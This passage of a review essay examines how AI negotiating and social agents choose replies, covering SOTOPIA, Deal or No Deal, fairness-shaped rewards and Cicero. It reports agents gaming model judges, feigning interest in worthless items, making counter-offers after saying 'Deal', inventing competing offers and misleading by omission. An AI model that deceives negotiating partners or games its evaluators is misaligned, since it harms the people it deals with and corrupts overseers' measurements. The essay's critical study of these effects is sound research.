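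Repeated selection also changes the conversations that the scorer evaluates. In the bound by Huang and colleagues, ε is the scorer's error on ordinary drafts in reply to a given message. After nine selected replies and nine human reactions, the tenth message may be part of a kind of conversation that was rare in the scorer's training data, and the scorer's error there could be much larger. The correlation ρ can shift as well. Once Ravi has spoken to the landlord, even an honest and generous offer from Dana's agent may do little for either Dana or Ravi, because Ravi no longer believes it.

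## Simulated conversations scored by language models

Researchers can test a social agent without human participants by having two language models play characters, each with a private goal, and a third model rate the conversation afterwards. These tests run over many turns, so they capture effects that the formulas for a single batch of drafts leave out, such as a partner reacting badly and ending the conversation. But the partner and the judge are both models, and people may react and judge differently.

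### The SOTOPIA environment

Much of this research uses *SOTOPIA*, a role-play environment from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023). It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with an age, an occupation, a personality and a secret. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, wrote the scenarios and characters, and the researchers checked the scenarios by hand. In one scenario, a man is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90.

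The characters take turns, and neither can see the other's goal. On each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. The conversation ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. A judge then rates each character on seven dimensions. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings when models played the characters.

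| Dimension | What the judge rates | Range | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | What the character gained or lost | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | Whether the conversation helped or harmed the character's relationships and reputation | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| Believability | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
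| Knowledge | New and important information the character gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Social rules | Breaches of norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Secret | Whether the character kept its secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

Of the seven scores, the relationship score is the closest to cooperativeness, but it doesn't measure what the partner gains. If the seller gets $90 for the chair and the two part on good terms, the seller can have a full goal score and a positive relationship score even though the buyer paid $10 more than its target. The judge also gives the buyer a goal score, but papers that train agents in SOTOPIA mainly report the trained agent's scores, so readers can't work out the joint outcome from their main results.

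To check GPT-4 as a judge, Zhou and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 200 conversations and gave GPT-4 the same instructions. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's ratings matched theirs best on goal completion. On relationship, the correlation was 0.56, which means the two sets of ratings share only about 31% of their variation. When GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher score. Correlation doesn't measure that kind of error, because a judge that added two points to every human score would still correlate perfectly with people.

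### What the scores select

Most SOTOPIA research has used these scores for training, not for choosing replies during a conversation.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, used goal scores from GPT-4 to select whole conversations for training. GPT-4 also generated 100 new tasks for each round of training, and models played each task ten times with different pairs of characters. In the first stage, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-4's conversations. For each task and each side, they kept the two conversations with the highest goal scores, plus any others that passed a threshold. In the second stage, the model played the tasks itself, and the researchers trained it on the top two of every ten of its own conversations.

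Scoring a conversation only as a whole gives a decisive offer the same credit as small talk. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) therefore scored individual messages. The researchers had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rate how much each message in a finished conversation had contributed to the result. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied each by the conversation's goal score, so a message rated two-thirds in a conversation that scored 9 would get 6. They did the same for relationship and knowledge, rescaled the three scores to a common range and averaged them.

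A reward model then learned to predict this average from the message and the conversation before it. Its input doesn't include the partner's answer, but the judge that labelled its training data had access to that answer, so the reward model's score contains an implicit forecast of how the partner will react. This forecast seems to matter a great deal. When GPT-4o labelled each message without access to the rest of the conversation, the trained agent reached a goal score of 6.69 on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, slightly below the 6.76 it had before this training. With labels based on the full conversation, it reached 7.81. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, first trained to imitate GPT-4o. During reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 candidate replies at a time.

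*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* trains an agent that writes a short strategy for each turn and then a reply that follows it. In training, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecasts the outcome of eight candidate strategies. Each strategy earns up to 5 points for the goal and loses 1 or 2 for each predicted harm, such as a damaged relationship or a leaked secret. The generator then drafts eight replies based on the best strategy. The reward for a reply depends on how much of the remaining distance to the goal it covers. For example, a reply that raises the goal score from 6 to 8 covers half of the remaining 4 points and earns a reward of 0.75, where 0.5 means no change.

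The judge's goal scores are noisy, which is a problem for any method that compares candidates. In one check, the judge rated eight versions of each of 50 dialogues. The versions differed only in details such as an extra space or one substituted word, yet the variance of the eight scores was as high as 0.6. The method therefore uses goal scores only if their variance across the eight replies exceeds 0.3, and otherwise rewards replies for following the strategy. If a judge with a noise variance of 0.3 (a standard deviation of 0.55) rated eight equally good replies, the highest score would be about 0.8 points above the average by chance.

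With GPT-4o as partner and judge, this agent scored 7.65 for goal completion on the hard scenarios. The same model scored 7.11 after imitation alone and 7.23 after reinforcement learning on goal completion alone. GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. None of the three training methods involves comparing candidate replies after training.

### The same scorers at reply time

Yu and colleagues also tested their reward models with best-of-n, but they don't state n. The Qwen model that had been trained only to imitate GPT-4o generated the candidate replies and also played the partner. The test allows a rare comparison between selection and training, because both used the same reward models, the same 14 hard scenarios and the same judge, GPT-4o.

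| What the reward model scores | Goal, after training | Relationship, after training | Goal, with best-of-n | Relationship, with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (baseline) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| Contribution to the goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 6.97 | 2.44 |
| Contribution to the relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 6.83 | 2.86 |
| Contribution to knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 7.04 | 2.61 |
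| Average of those three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 6.85 | 2.48 |
| Share of the goal score, divided among the messages | 6.74 | 1.82 | 7.20 | 2.58 |

All eight reward models in the experiment, including three not shown here, raised goal completion when used to select replies, but only by 0.03 to 0.44 points. The average of the three scores was by far the best reward for training, where it added 1.05 points, but it added only 0.09 in selection. The score in the last row had no effect on goal completion in training but was the best of the eight for selection. Across all eight, the correlation between the goal results from training and from selection was about 0.03. Some of that mismatch is probably chance, since the differences in selection are so small.

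Another likely reason is that selection could only choose from the imitation model's drafts. Training on the average of the three scores lengthened the average message from 37 words to 77, and the imitation model probably rarely wrote one that long.

Selecting replies for the relationship raised the relationship score by 0.37 and goal completion by 0.07. Selecting for the goal raised goal completion by 0.21 and lowered the relationship score by 0.05. Under the two-value model of the previous section, we would expect roughly these results if relationship and goal scores were nearly uncorrelated among this generator's drafts.

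### Looking ahead and learning from a critic

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) presents GDP-Zero, which uses lookahead at reply time without any training. Its task is to persuade someone to donate to a charity. Before each message, it searches a tree of possible moves, such as an emotional appeal or a question about the person's views. ChatGPT proposes the moves, writes the messages, plays the other person and estimates how well the persuasion is going. The search runs more simulations of moves that have gone well so far, so it needs fewer in total than if it tried every move equally often.

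In comparisons, GDP-Zero's replies beat ChatGPT's ordinary replies up to 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In live chats, people also rated GDP-Zero as more persuasive. The gains are modest for a method that simulates many exchanges per message. They also concern only the speaker's goal, so a donor who later regretted the gift would count as a success.

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, had one model sell a balloon to another in a bargaining game while a third acted as critic. After a game, the critic advised one of the players, which then played again with the earlier game and the advice in its prompt. This is a form of refinement that improves the next game instead of the next draft. Stronger models got better prices over successive rounds, but they also became more likely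 to end without a deal. Some weaker models couldn't make use of the advice.

An average price taken over completed deals leaves out the games that end without a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the balloon cost the seller $10 and is worth $20 to the buyer. At a price of $15, with 95 deals in 100 games, each side gains $475 in total. If coaching raises the price to $16 but only 75 games end in a deal, the seller gains $450 and the buyer $300, so both are worse off even though the average price rose.

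### Does goal completion cost the relationship?

In most of the SOTOPIA results, the relationship score rises with goal completion or stays about the same. Wang and colleagues selected conversations only for goal completion, yet human raters' average relationship score on the hard scenarios rose from −0.64 for the original model to 1.27 after both stages of training. In the Sotopia-RL experiments, training on the goal alone did not change the relationship score. Training on the relationship alone raised goal completion to 7.24, as much as training on the goal did, possibly because a partner who likes the agent is more willing to agree to what it wants.

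The hierarchical method's relationship scores are available only for its trained agent and for versions trained with one reward removed, so they don't show whether training improved on the starting model's score. They do suggest that the reward based on a forecast of how each strategy would end, which deducted points for damage to the relationship, helps protect it. The complete version scored 7.63 for the goal and 3.40 for the relationship, and removing the forecast reward lowered these to 7.20 and 2.96. Removing the goal reward for individual replies lowered the goal score about as much, to 7.21, but left the relationship score almost unchanged at 3.39.

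When Yu and colleagues divided the goal score among the messages and trained on the shares, goal completion across all 90 scenarios rose from 7.80 to 7.97, while the relationship score fell from 3.08 to 2.76. Giving every message the full goal score lowered both scores. The way credit is assigned to individual messages can therefore affect the partner even when the stated aim, goal completion, stays the same.

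These results come from fairly favourable conditions. Zhou and colleagues describe most of their scenarios as fundamentally cooperative, so goal completion and good relations should often go together. The models also started out as rather timid negotiators. In one bargaining task, GPT-4 opened with its own target price of $454, while a person in the same position opened at $400 and so had room to move. On 20 especially hard tasks, people scored about 6 for goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85 when its partner was a person. Their relationship scores were similar, at 0.6 to 0.8 for people and 0.7 for GPT-4. An agent that concedes too much at first can pursue its goal somewhat harder without harming anyone, but we can't tell from these results how much harder.

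Some harms also don't show up in the relationship score. Across all 90 scenarios, the Sotopia-RL agent's score for keeping its own secrets dropped from −0.09 to −0.61, and to −1.31 when goal completion counted double in the training score. An agent acting for Dana in her dispute with Ravi might get on well with him by telling him things she wanted kept private. GPT-4's ratings of secrecy agreed poorly with people's ratings in the original SOTOPIA test, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

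The scoring has no separate dimension for honesty. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help an agent get a better result in a negotiation, and their method could reward the agent for making one. The social-rules dimension might catch some lies, but their training score didn't include it.

### Judges that overrate the agents they helped to train

Wang and colleagues had both GPT-4 and people rate 28 conversations per agent on the hard scenarios. GPT-4 had also selected the training conversations.

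| Agent | Goal, rated by GPT-4 | Goal, rated by people | Relationship, rated by GPT-4 | Relationship, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | −0.29 | −0.64 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then on its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
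| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 1.43 | 0.95 |

GPT-4 rated the untrained model's goal completion 0.36 points higher than people did, and the fully trained model's 1.42 points higher. Training therefore raised the score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings but only 1.40 in people's. GPT-4's ratings put the small trained model almost level with GPT-4 itself, while people's ratings put it about a point behind.

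In the relationship columns, GPT-4 did not overrate the trained agents, and people gave the fully trained one slightly higher scores than GPT-4 did. The overrating therefore appears on the dimension the researchers selected for, which fits the over-optimisation described in the previous section.

Another possible explanation is that the small model learned GPT-4's phrasing without all of its skill, and that GPT-4, as the judge, gave it credit for the phrasing. Training the model on its own best conversations widened the gap from 0.36 to only 0.64, while training it on GPT-4's conversations widened it to 1.27. A general preference on GPT-4's part for its own style can't fully explain the larger gap, because GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by only 0.64.

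With so few conversations, these differences are uncertain. In the human ratings, the fully trained model's advantage over the untrained one in goal completion narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). GPT-4 also rated a larger set, of 140 conversations, in which the second stage of training added only 0.09 points to the first stage's score, compared with 0.89 in the table. When Yu and colleagues applied the same two-stage training to Qwen2.5-7B, the second stage lowered goal completion across all scenarios from 7.80 to 7.36 and the relationship score from 3.08 to 2.52.

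Their own agent shows a similar gap between judges. GPT-4o rated its goal completion 0.97 points above that of an agent trained by the SOTOPIA-π method, while four human annotators from the research team put the difference at 0.48. The researchers take the human result as evidence that the agent isn't just exploiting the judge. It does support an improvement, but one about half as large as in GPT-4o's ratings. The benefit of adding relationship and knowledge to the training score was 0.60 points with GPT-4o as judge and 0.09 with people. The human ratings covered 28 conversations per method, while the GPT-4o figures match its averages for the full set of 140, so some of the gap could come from the choice of conversations.

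Length may also have influenced the judge. The Sotopia-RL agent wrote messages twice as long and kept conversations going for almost 20 turns on average, up from about 14. Yu and colleagues interpret this as sustained interaction and richer contributions. People playing SOTOPIA characters used about 17 words per turn and still achieved more of their goals than GPT-4, which used about 46. If a judge tends to reward length as a sign of effort or warmth, training will produce longer messages whether or not they help anyone.

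### One family of models in every role

In SOTOPIA-π, GPT-4 wrote the training tasks, supplied the example conversations, selected the best ones and judged the results, while GPT-3.5 played the partner. In Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o supplied the examples, scored the messages and judged the results, and the partner in the main tests was either GPT-4o or a model trained to imitate it. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* used Claude for its training rewards so that the agent wouldn't be optimized for the final judge's scoring, but GPT-4o still supplied the examples, played the partner and gave the final scores.

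This arrangement makes mistakes harder to notice. If models in one family are too easily persuaded by long, sympathetic messages, the generator learns to write them, the partner gives way, and the judge records both a goal achieved and a warmer relationship. A judge from another family might mark the messages down for length, but the partner would still have agreed, so changing the judge would not remove the mistake from the conversation.

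Yu and colleagues tested their agent with five different judges and five different partners. The choice of judge made only a moderate difference. All five gave the agent a higher goal score than the imitation model, by between 0.86 and 1.49 points. The choice of partner mattered more:

| Partner | Imitation model's goal score | Sotopia-RL agent's goal score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
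| Imitation model | 6.76 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

The goal score rose with every partner, which the researchers cite as a sign that there was no reward hacking, but the gain with GPT-4o was almost nine times the gain with Claude. With Claude, the average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. With DeepSeek-V3, the version trained on the goal alone had a lower goal score than the imitation model, 5.57 against 6.00. Much of what the agent learned therefore seems to work best with particular partners.

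People could differ from all five. When Zhou and colleagues put GPT-4 and people in the same scenarios, GPT-4 tended to repeat back what the other character had said and propose a compromise, such as taking turns to choose the music. People more often answered directly and held out for what they wanted. If simulated partners give way too easily, a pushy message works in simulation when it wouldn't work on a person, and the relationship score doesn't reflect any resentment it might cause. The two Sotopia training projects and the hierarchical one did not test their agents in live conversation with people. Yu and colleagues list this as future work and warn that current tests may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

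## Bargaining and strategy games against people

Bargaining games against people avoid two weaknesses of simulated conversations. The rules determine each side's score, so no judge has to estimate the result, and a person can refuse a deal that a model would accept.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced lookahead to negotiation in free text. In the game, two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and must agree how to divide it. Each player has a private value for each type of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. When the conversation ends, each player records the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if their records differ or if they give up,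 which they may do after ten turns.

The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and trained a small neural network to imitate them. Because the network learned to predict both players' messages, it could write an agent's messages and also simulate a partner. The imitation agent was fluent but compromised too readily, so the researchers tried two ways to make it pursue points. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised against a fixed copy of itself. The second was lookahead:

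```
lookahead(conversation, own_values):
    repeat 10 times:
        draft = network.sample_message(conversation)
        draft.score = 0
        repeat 5 times:
            ending = network.simulate_both_players(conversation + draft)
            deal = most likely division of the items after ending
            draft.score += own points from deal × probability of deal
    return the draft with the highest score
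```

The agent simulates 50 continuations for each message it sends. It multiplies its own points from each simulated deal by the probability the network assigns to that deal, because the players score nothing if they record different divisions. It doesn't count the partner's points.

Four agents then played against people on Mechanical Turk, in scenarios that were not in the training data. Lewis and colleagues told these people that their partner was another person, and few seemed to notice that it was not. Conversations without an agreement count as zero in the scores below. A deal is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if neither player could gain points without the other losing some.

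| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Joint outcome | Agreement | Efficient deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Lookahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and lookahead | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Lookahead alone raised the agent's score by 0.5 points and lowered the person's by 0.4, so their joint score hardly changed. It's hard to call this a harm, because the imitation agent had been giving points away and the new split was close to even. The combined agent was the only one to outscore its human partners, so a developer who ranked the agents by whether they beat their opponents would choose it. But it had the worst joint score of all the agents. It earned slightly less than the imitation agent, and its partners earned 1.6 points less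 than the imitation agent's partners.

Selection also did better here than training, although both relied on the same simulated partner. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the agent's own score as well as the person's, and the reason is unclear. One test suggests that lookahead strayed further from human conversation than training did, even though it only picks among the imitation agent's drafts. When the agents ranked 2,083 human messages, the one a person had sent came 844th on average for the lookahead agent and 518th for the trained one. Lewis and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

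### A simulated partner that doesn't walk away

Against the imitation agent, the combined agent scored 8.3 to its partner's 4.2 and reached agreement in 94.4% of conversations, compared with 57.2% against people. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference largely to people who preferred zero points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent. The simulated partner rarely did this, so both the training and the lookahead underweighted the risk of ending without a deal. The combined agent's conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, against 5.3 for the imitation agent. The agents that pursued points often rephrased the same demand each turn.

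The combined agent got better terms but fewer deals, like the coached balloon sellers in Fu and colleagues' simulations. It earned 8.0 points per completed deal with people, the most of the four agents, but it reached a deal in only 57.2% of conversations, so it averaged 4.6 points per conversation. Lookahead alone averaged 5.2, which the combined agent would have matched if it had reached a deal in 65% of conversations.

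A wrong forecast of the partner's response can lead the agent to choose the worse message. Suppose a demand is worth 9 points to the agent if the partner accepts it, and a moderate offer is worth 7. If the simulated partner accepts the demand 90% of the time and the offer 95% of the time, the expected values are 8.1 for the demand and 6.7 for the offer, so the agent sends the demand. If people actually accept the demand only 50% of the time and the offer 75% of the time, the true values are 4.5 and 5.3, and the offer would have been better for both players. Running more simulations reduces random error in the forecast, but it can't correct a partner model that accepts too often.

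The combined agent also sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. The same explanation fits this habit. In the training dialogues, messages that began this way usually came near the end, and the other player rarely kept negotiating afterwards. The simulated partner had learned this pattern, so a counter-offer that started with "Deal" looked likely to succeed.

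Completed deals with people improved, with the joint outcome per deal rising from 13.8 points for the imitation agent to 14.5 with lookahead and 15.1 for the combined agent. Some of this increase may be a selection effect, since people may have walked away from the scenarios where the two players' interests clashed most. Selection can't fully explain the improvement, because against the simulated partner the share of efficient deals rose from 49.6% to 74.8% while the agreement rate also rose. An agent that doesn't settle for the first acceptable division probably has more chances to find a trade that suits both sides.

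Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which an agent feigned interest in worthless items so that it could later "compromise" by conceding them. In one game, the items were four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued only the hats, at 5 points each, while the person valued each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6, the highest possible combined score. The feint therefore didn't lower the total, but it may have affected how the points were split. A person who knew that the agent had no use for the books might have held out for one of the hats, which would have given the person 8 points and the agent 5.

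Nobody programmed the agents to feign interest. Lewis and colleagues point out that deceptive messages tend to have a low probability under the imitation model, because the people in the training data were mostly honest, but can still earn a high score. Selecting among ten drafts can make a given message up to ten times as likely to be sent. The paper doesn't report how often each agent feigned interest, so the size of any increase is unknown. People also open negotiations by asking for more than they need, and an agent that imitates them will sometimes do the same even without lookahead.

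### Teaching a selfish agent to avoid walkaways

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the training data. About 80% of the human dialogues ended in agreement, so a model that imitates them learns to accept almost anything. An agent trained against that model never learns the value of a concession. When two copies of such an agent played each other, they kept repeating their demands, and their joint outcome averaged about 2 points.

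The researchers tried two remedies on the same game. One changed the reward. In place of the agent's own points x, a "fair" agent received

U = x − 0.75·max(0, y − x) − 0.75·max(0, x − y)

where y is the partner's score. A division of 8 to 4 in the agent's favour is then worth 5, and a division of 6 to 6 is worth 6. The other remedy changed the simulated partner. Some agents trained against an agent that was itself selfish, and if a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides scored zero. The agent's reward could still be purely its own points, but it now experienced what happens when nobody gives way.

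Chawla and colleagues trained six agents with different combinations of reward and partner, and had each one play about 100 people.

| Reward | Simulated partner in training | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint outcome | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitation agent | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
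| Fairness | Imitation agent | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fairness | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fairness | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

People's points differed significantly depending on which agent they played, but the agents' own points did not. People earned the most with the selfish agent that had trained against a selfish partner, even though its reward ignored their points. This agent reached more deals than the other selfish agents and had the highest joint outcome per completed deal, at 13.39. In one game, the person valued only the book, while the ball was worth half the agent's points. After haggling, the agent took the ball and two hats for 7 points, and the person got the book, which was worth all 10 of their points.

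Chawla and colleagues compare this result to Adam Smith's invisible hand. As in the flatmate example, though, a selfish agent has a reason to leave its partner a decent share only if the partner can recognise a poor deal and refuse it. The fair agents are also a good alternative, because their fairness did not measurably lower their own scores. Similarly, in the earlier two-attribute example, the agent lost little by giving a small weight to its partner's interests.

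People who played the fair agents liked them more and were more satisfied than people who played the selfish agent with the best joint outcome, even though they earned slightly fewer points. On five-point scales, the fair agents scored 3.79 to 3.87 for likeability and 4.23 to 4.33 for satisfaction, compared with 3.50 and 3.96 for the selfish agent. A score based only on points would miss this difference, which matters more if the two sides have to deal with each other again.

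The experiment changed the training, not how the agent chose among replies. A similar correction should be possible when the agent chooses a reply, if the lookahead simulates a partner who can refuse. Chawla and colleagues cite some support for this from earlier work by Yang and colleagues, whose agent estimated its partner's personality in a buyer-seller game, looked one step ahead and reached agreement more often.

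### Language-model negotiators in 2025 and 2026

Recent negotiating agents use general language models, and most tests match them against other models or programmed opponents. The closest successor to the 2017 lookahead agent is a method from Google and the University of Maryland, described in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In this method, the same two players negotiate repeatedly. At each turn, the agent drafts several distinct strategies, such as an even split or tit-for-tat, and writes a candidate action for each. A second language model reads transcripts of earlier games, summarises how the opponent behaves, and plays the opponent in simulated continuations. The agent then picks the candidate with the best simulated result for itself.

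This addresses the weakness of the 2017 simulator, because an opponent who walked away last time can also walk away in the simulation. Liu and colleagues report substantially better results over repeated games than with several alternatives. Without this method, two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to improve over 20 games, even though they could read transcripts of earlier games. Liu and colleagues also proved that no single strategy is best against every opponent in these games, which is a good reason to model the particular opponent.

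One design choice could hurt the agent when it negotiates with people. When the opponent model is unsure how the opponent would respond, it is instructed to predict a response that favours the agent. Over many games this encourages useful experiments, because a refusal is added to the history and corrects the forecast. But in a single negotiation with a stranger there is no history yet, and optimism would push the agent towards the same overconfident demands as in 2017.

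Whether selecting replies for one side can help the other also depends on the type of game. In Liu and colleagues' buyer-seller game, the two sides divide a fixed sum, so selecting replies for the seller can only take money from the buyer or lose the sale. In their resource-exchange game, each side can trade things it values less for things it values more, so a better reply can help both.

An accurate forecast of the other side does not guarantee a good deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked summary of the other side's preferences. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood this information early on. Yet when only the seller had it, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got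 worse, because the seller tended to accommodate the buyer without asking for much in return. When both sides had it, the joint outcome rose from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal contract counts as 1. Instructing the models to name a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

Cosentino and colleagues did not test selection among several drafts, but their result suggests that a lookahead agent needs an explicit score for its own side's interests, a good model of the partner, and drafts that contain real trades. The agent in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) meets these needs by choosing the deal before the wording. It keeps a probability for each of the six orders in which the opponent might rank three kinds of item. It lists the feasible divisions of the items, scores each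 by the agent's own utility and the opponent's expected utility, and then accepts, makes a counter-offer or walks away.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, ran 13 language-model agents through 1,800 price negotiations each against a programmed counterpart. The strongest models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the available gain they captured, so a scorer that rewards only agreement would barely distinguish their replies. In some of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides, and such a scorer would reward the mistake of agreeing anyway. The high deal rates don't show that people would agree as often. The combined agent of 2017 also reached 94% in simulation, although Zhang and colleagues' counterpart can at least walk away.

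Profit is also a limited score. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiation dialogues and tested which measures predicted their choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, profit alone reached 0.68. A broader score reached 0.80 by also counting how far the buyer had moved the seller's price and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. The researchers fitted this score's weights to people's choices, so some advantage was to be expected. The score also omits the seller's gain, and two of its three parts rise as the price falls, so using it to pick replies could still hurt the seller.

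The drafts themselves may also be skewed. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people in a house sale where the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain, as did two copies of GPT-4o-mini. o4-mini invented a competing offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. By the arithmetic used for Dana's refusal, an agent that drafted 16 strategies independently at that 7% rate, with a scorer that always ranked an invented offer highest, would use one 69% of the time. The study didn't test selection, and larger models may behave differently.

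Human raters also give some support to deeper lookahead. In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025), people who evaluated bargaining dialogues found a two-level search more effective than a one-level search at reaching satisfactory deals, although the one-level version seemed to negotiate more rationally. This is weaker evidence than a bargaining partner's decision to accept or leave, because outside raters have nothing at stake in the deal.

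### How Cicero chooses its messages

Cicero is an agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. Promises aren't binding, but a player can achieve little without allies. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combines a planning program with a language model.

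The planner first predicts what every player is likely to do, given the board and the conversations so far, and picks Cicero's best move. It then considers which moves the recipient of the next message might plausibly make, either because they would benefit the recipient or because the conversation points to them. It picks the one with the highest expected value for Cicero. The two moves form an "intent". For example, if Cicero intends to enter Bulgaria with its partner's support, the language model drafts messages that ask for that support. The recipient's interests therefore help determine which moves the planner considers, but it chooses among them for Cicero's benefit.

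In Meta's Cicero, the language model writes several candidate messages, and a series of filters removes those that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the planned moves or strategically poor. Meta lists "maximize value" among the purposes of this step. Experts judged unfiltered messages in 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with the planned moves and 87% consistent with the state of the game. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, so without filters it would have sent roughly nine per game that contradicted its plan.

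Bakhtin and colleagues based Cicero's messages on the move it intends to play, which they say maximises its honesty. They also note that an honest message can reveal an attack to its victim, a risk that the filters help to limit. Cicero can therefore mislead a player without making a false statement, if a filter removes the candidate messages that would have warned that player. The planner also recalculates the intended move every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the most recent one, so a promise that matched the plan when it was sent may not match the final move.

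Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This result reflects the whole system, including a planner that is very strong on its own.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the effect of Cicero's messages from that of its strategy by running 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send either ordinary messages, messages restricted to game actions, or random messages from old human games. The best kind of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, and the margin of error included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. The content of the messages therefore made little difference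 to who won among copies of Cicero, though people might respond to messages more than Cicero does.

### Lies, promises and persuasion in 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games between Cicero and experienced human players. Each game had two to four people, who knew that at least one opponent was a program, and copies of Cicero took the other places. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 if every player had been equally good. It also held more supply centres than people did when playing the same power, for example 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

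Before each round of negotiation, people entered their planned moves. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as truthful or a lie. A program compared the promises and suggestions in the messages with the final moves.

| Messages sent to people | From Cicero | From people |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient thought it was a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Broke a commitment, according to the program | 0.76% | 1.5% |
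| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although the program that checked for broken commitments found fewer in Cicero's messages. These suspicions are weak evidence of dishonesty, because people were very poor at detecting lies. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five of these were among the 45 that the senders had admitted were lies. People also became good at recognising Cicero during a game, so some may have distrusted its messages because an AI wrote them.

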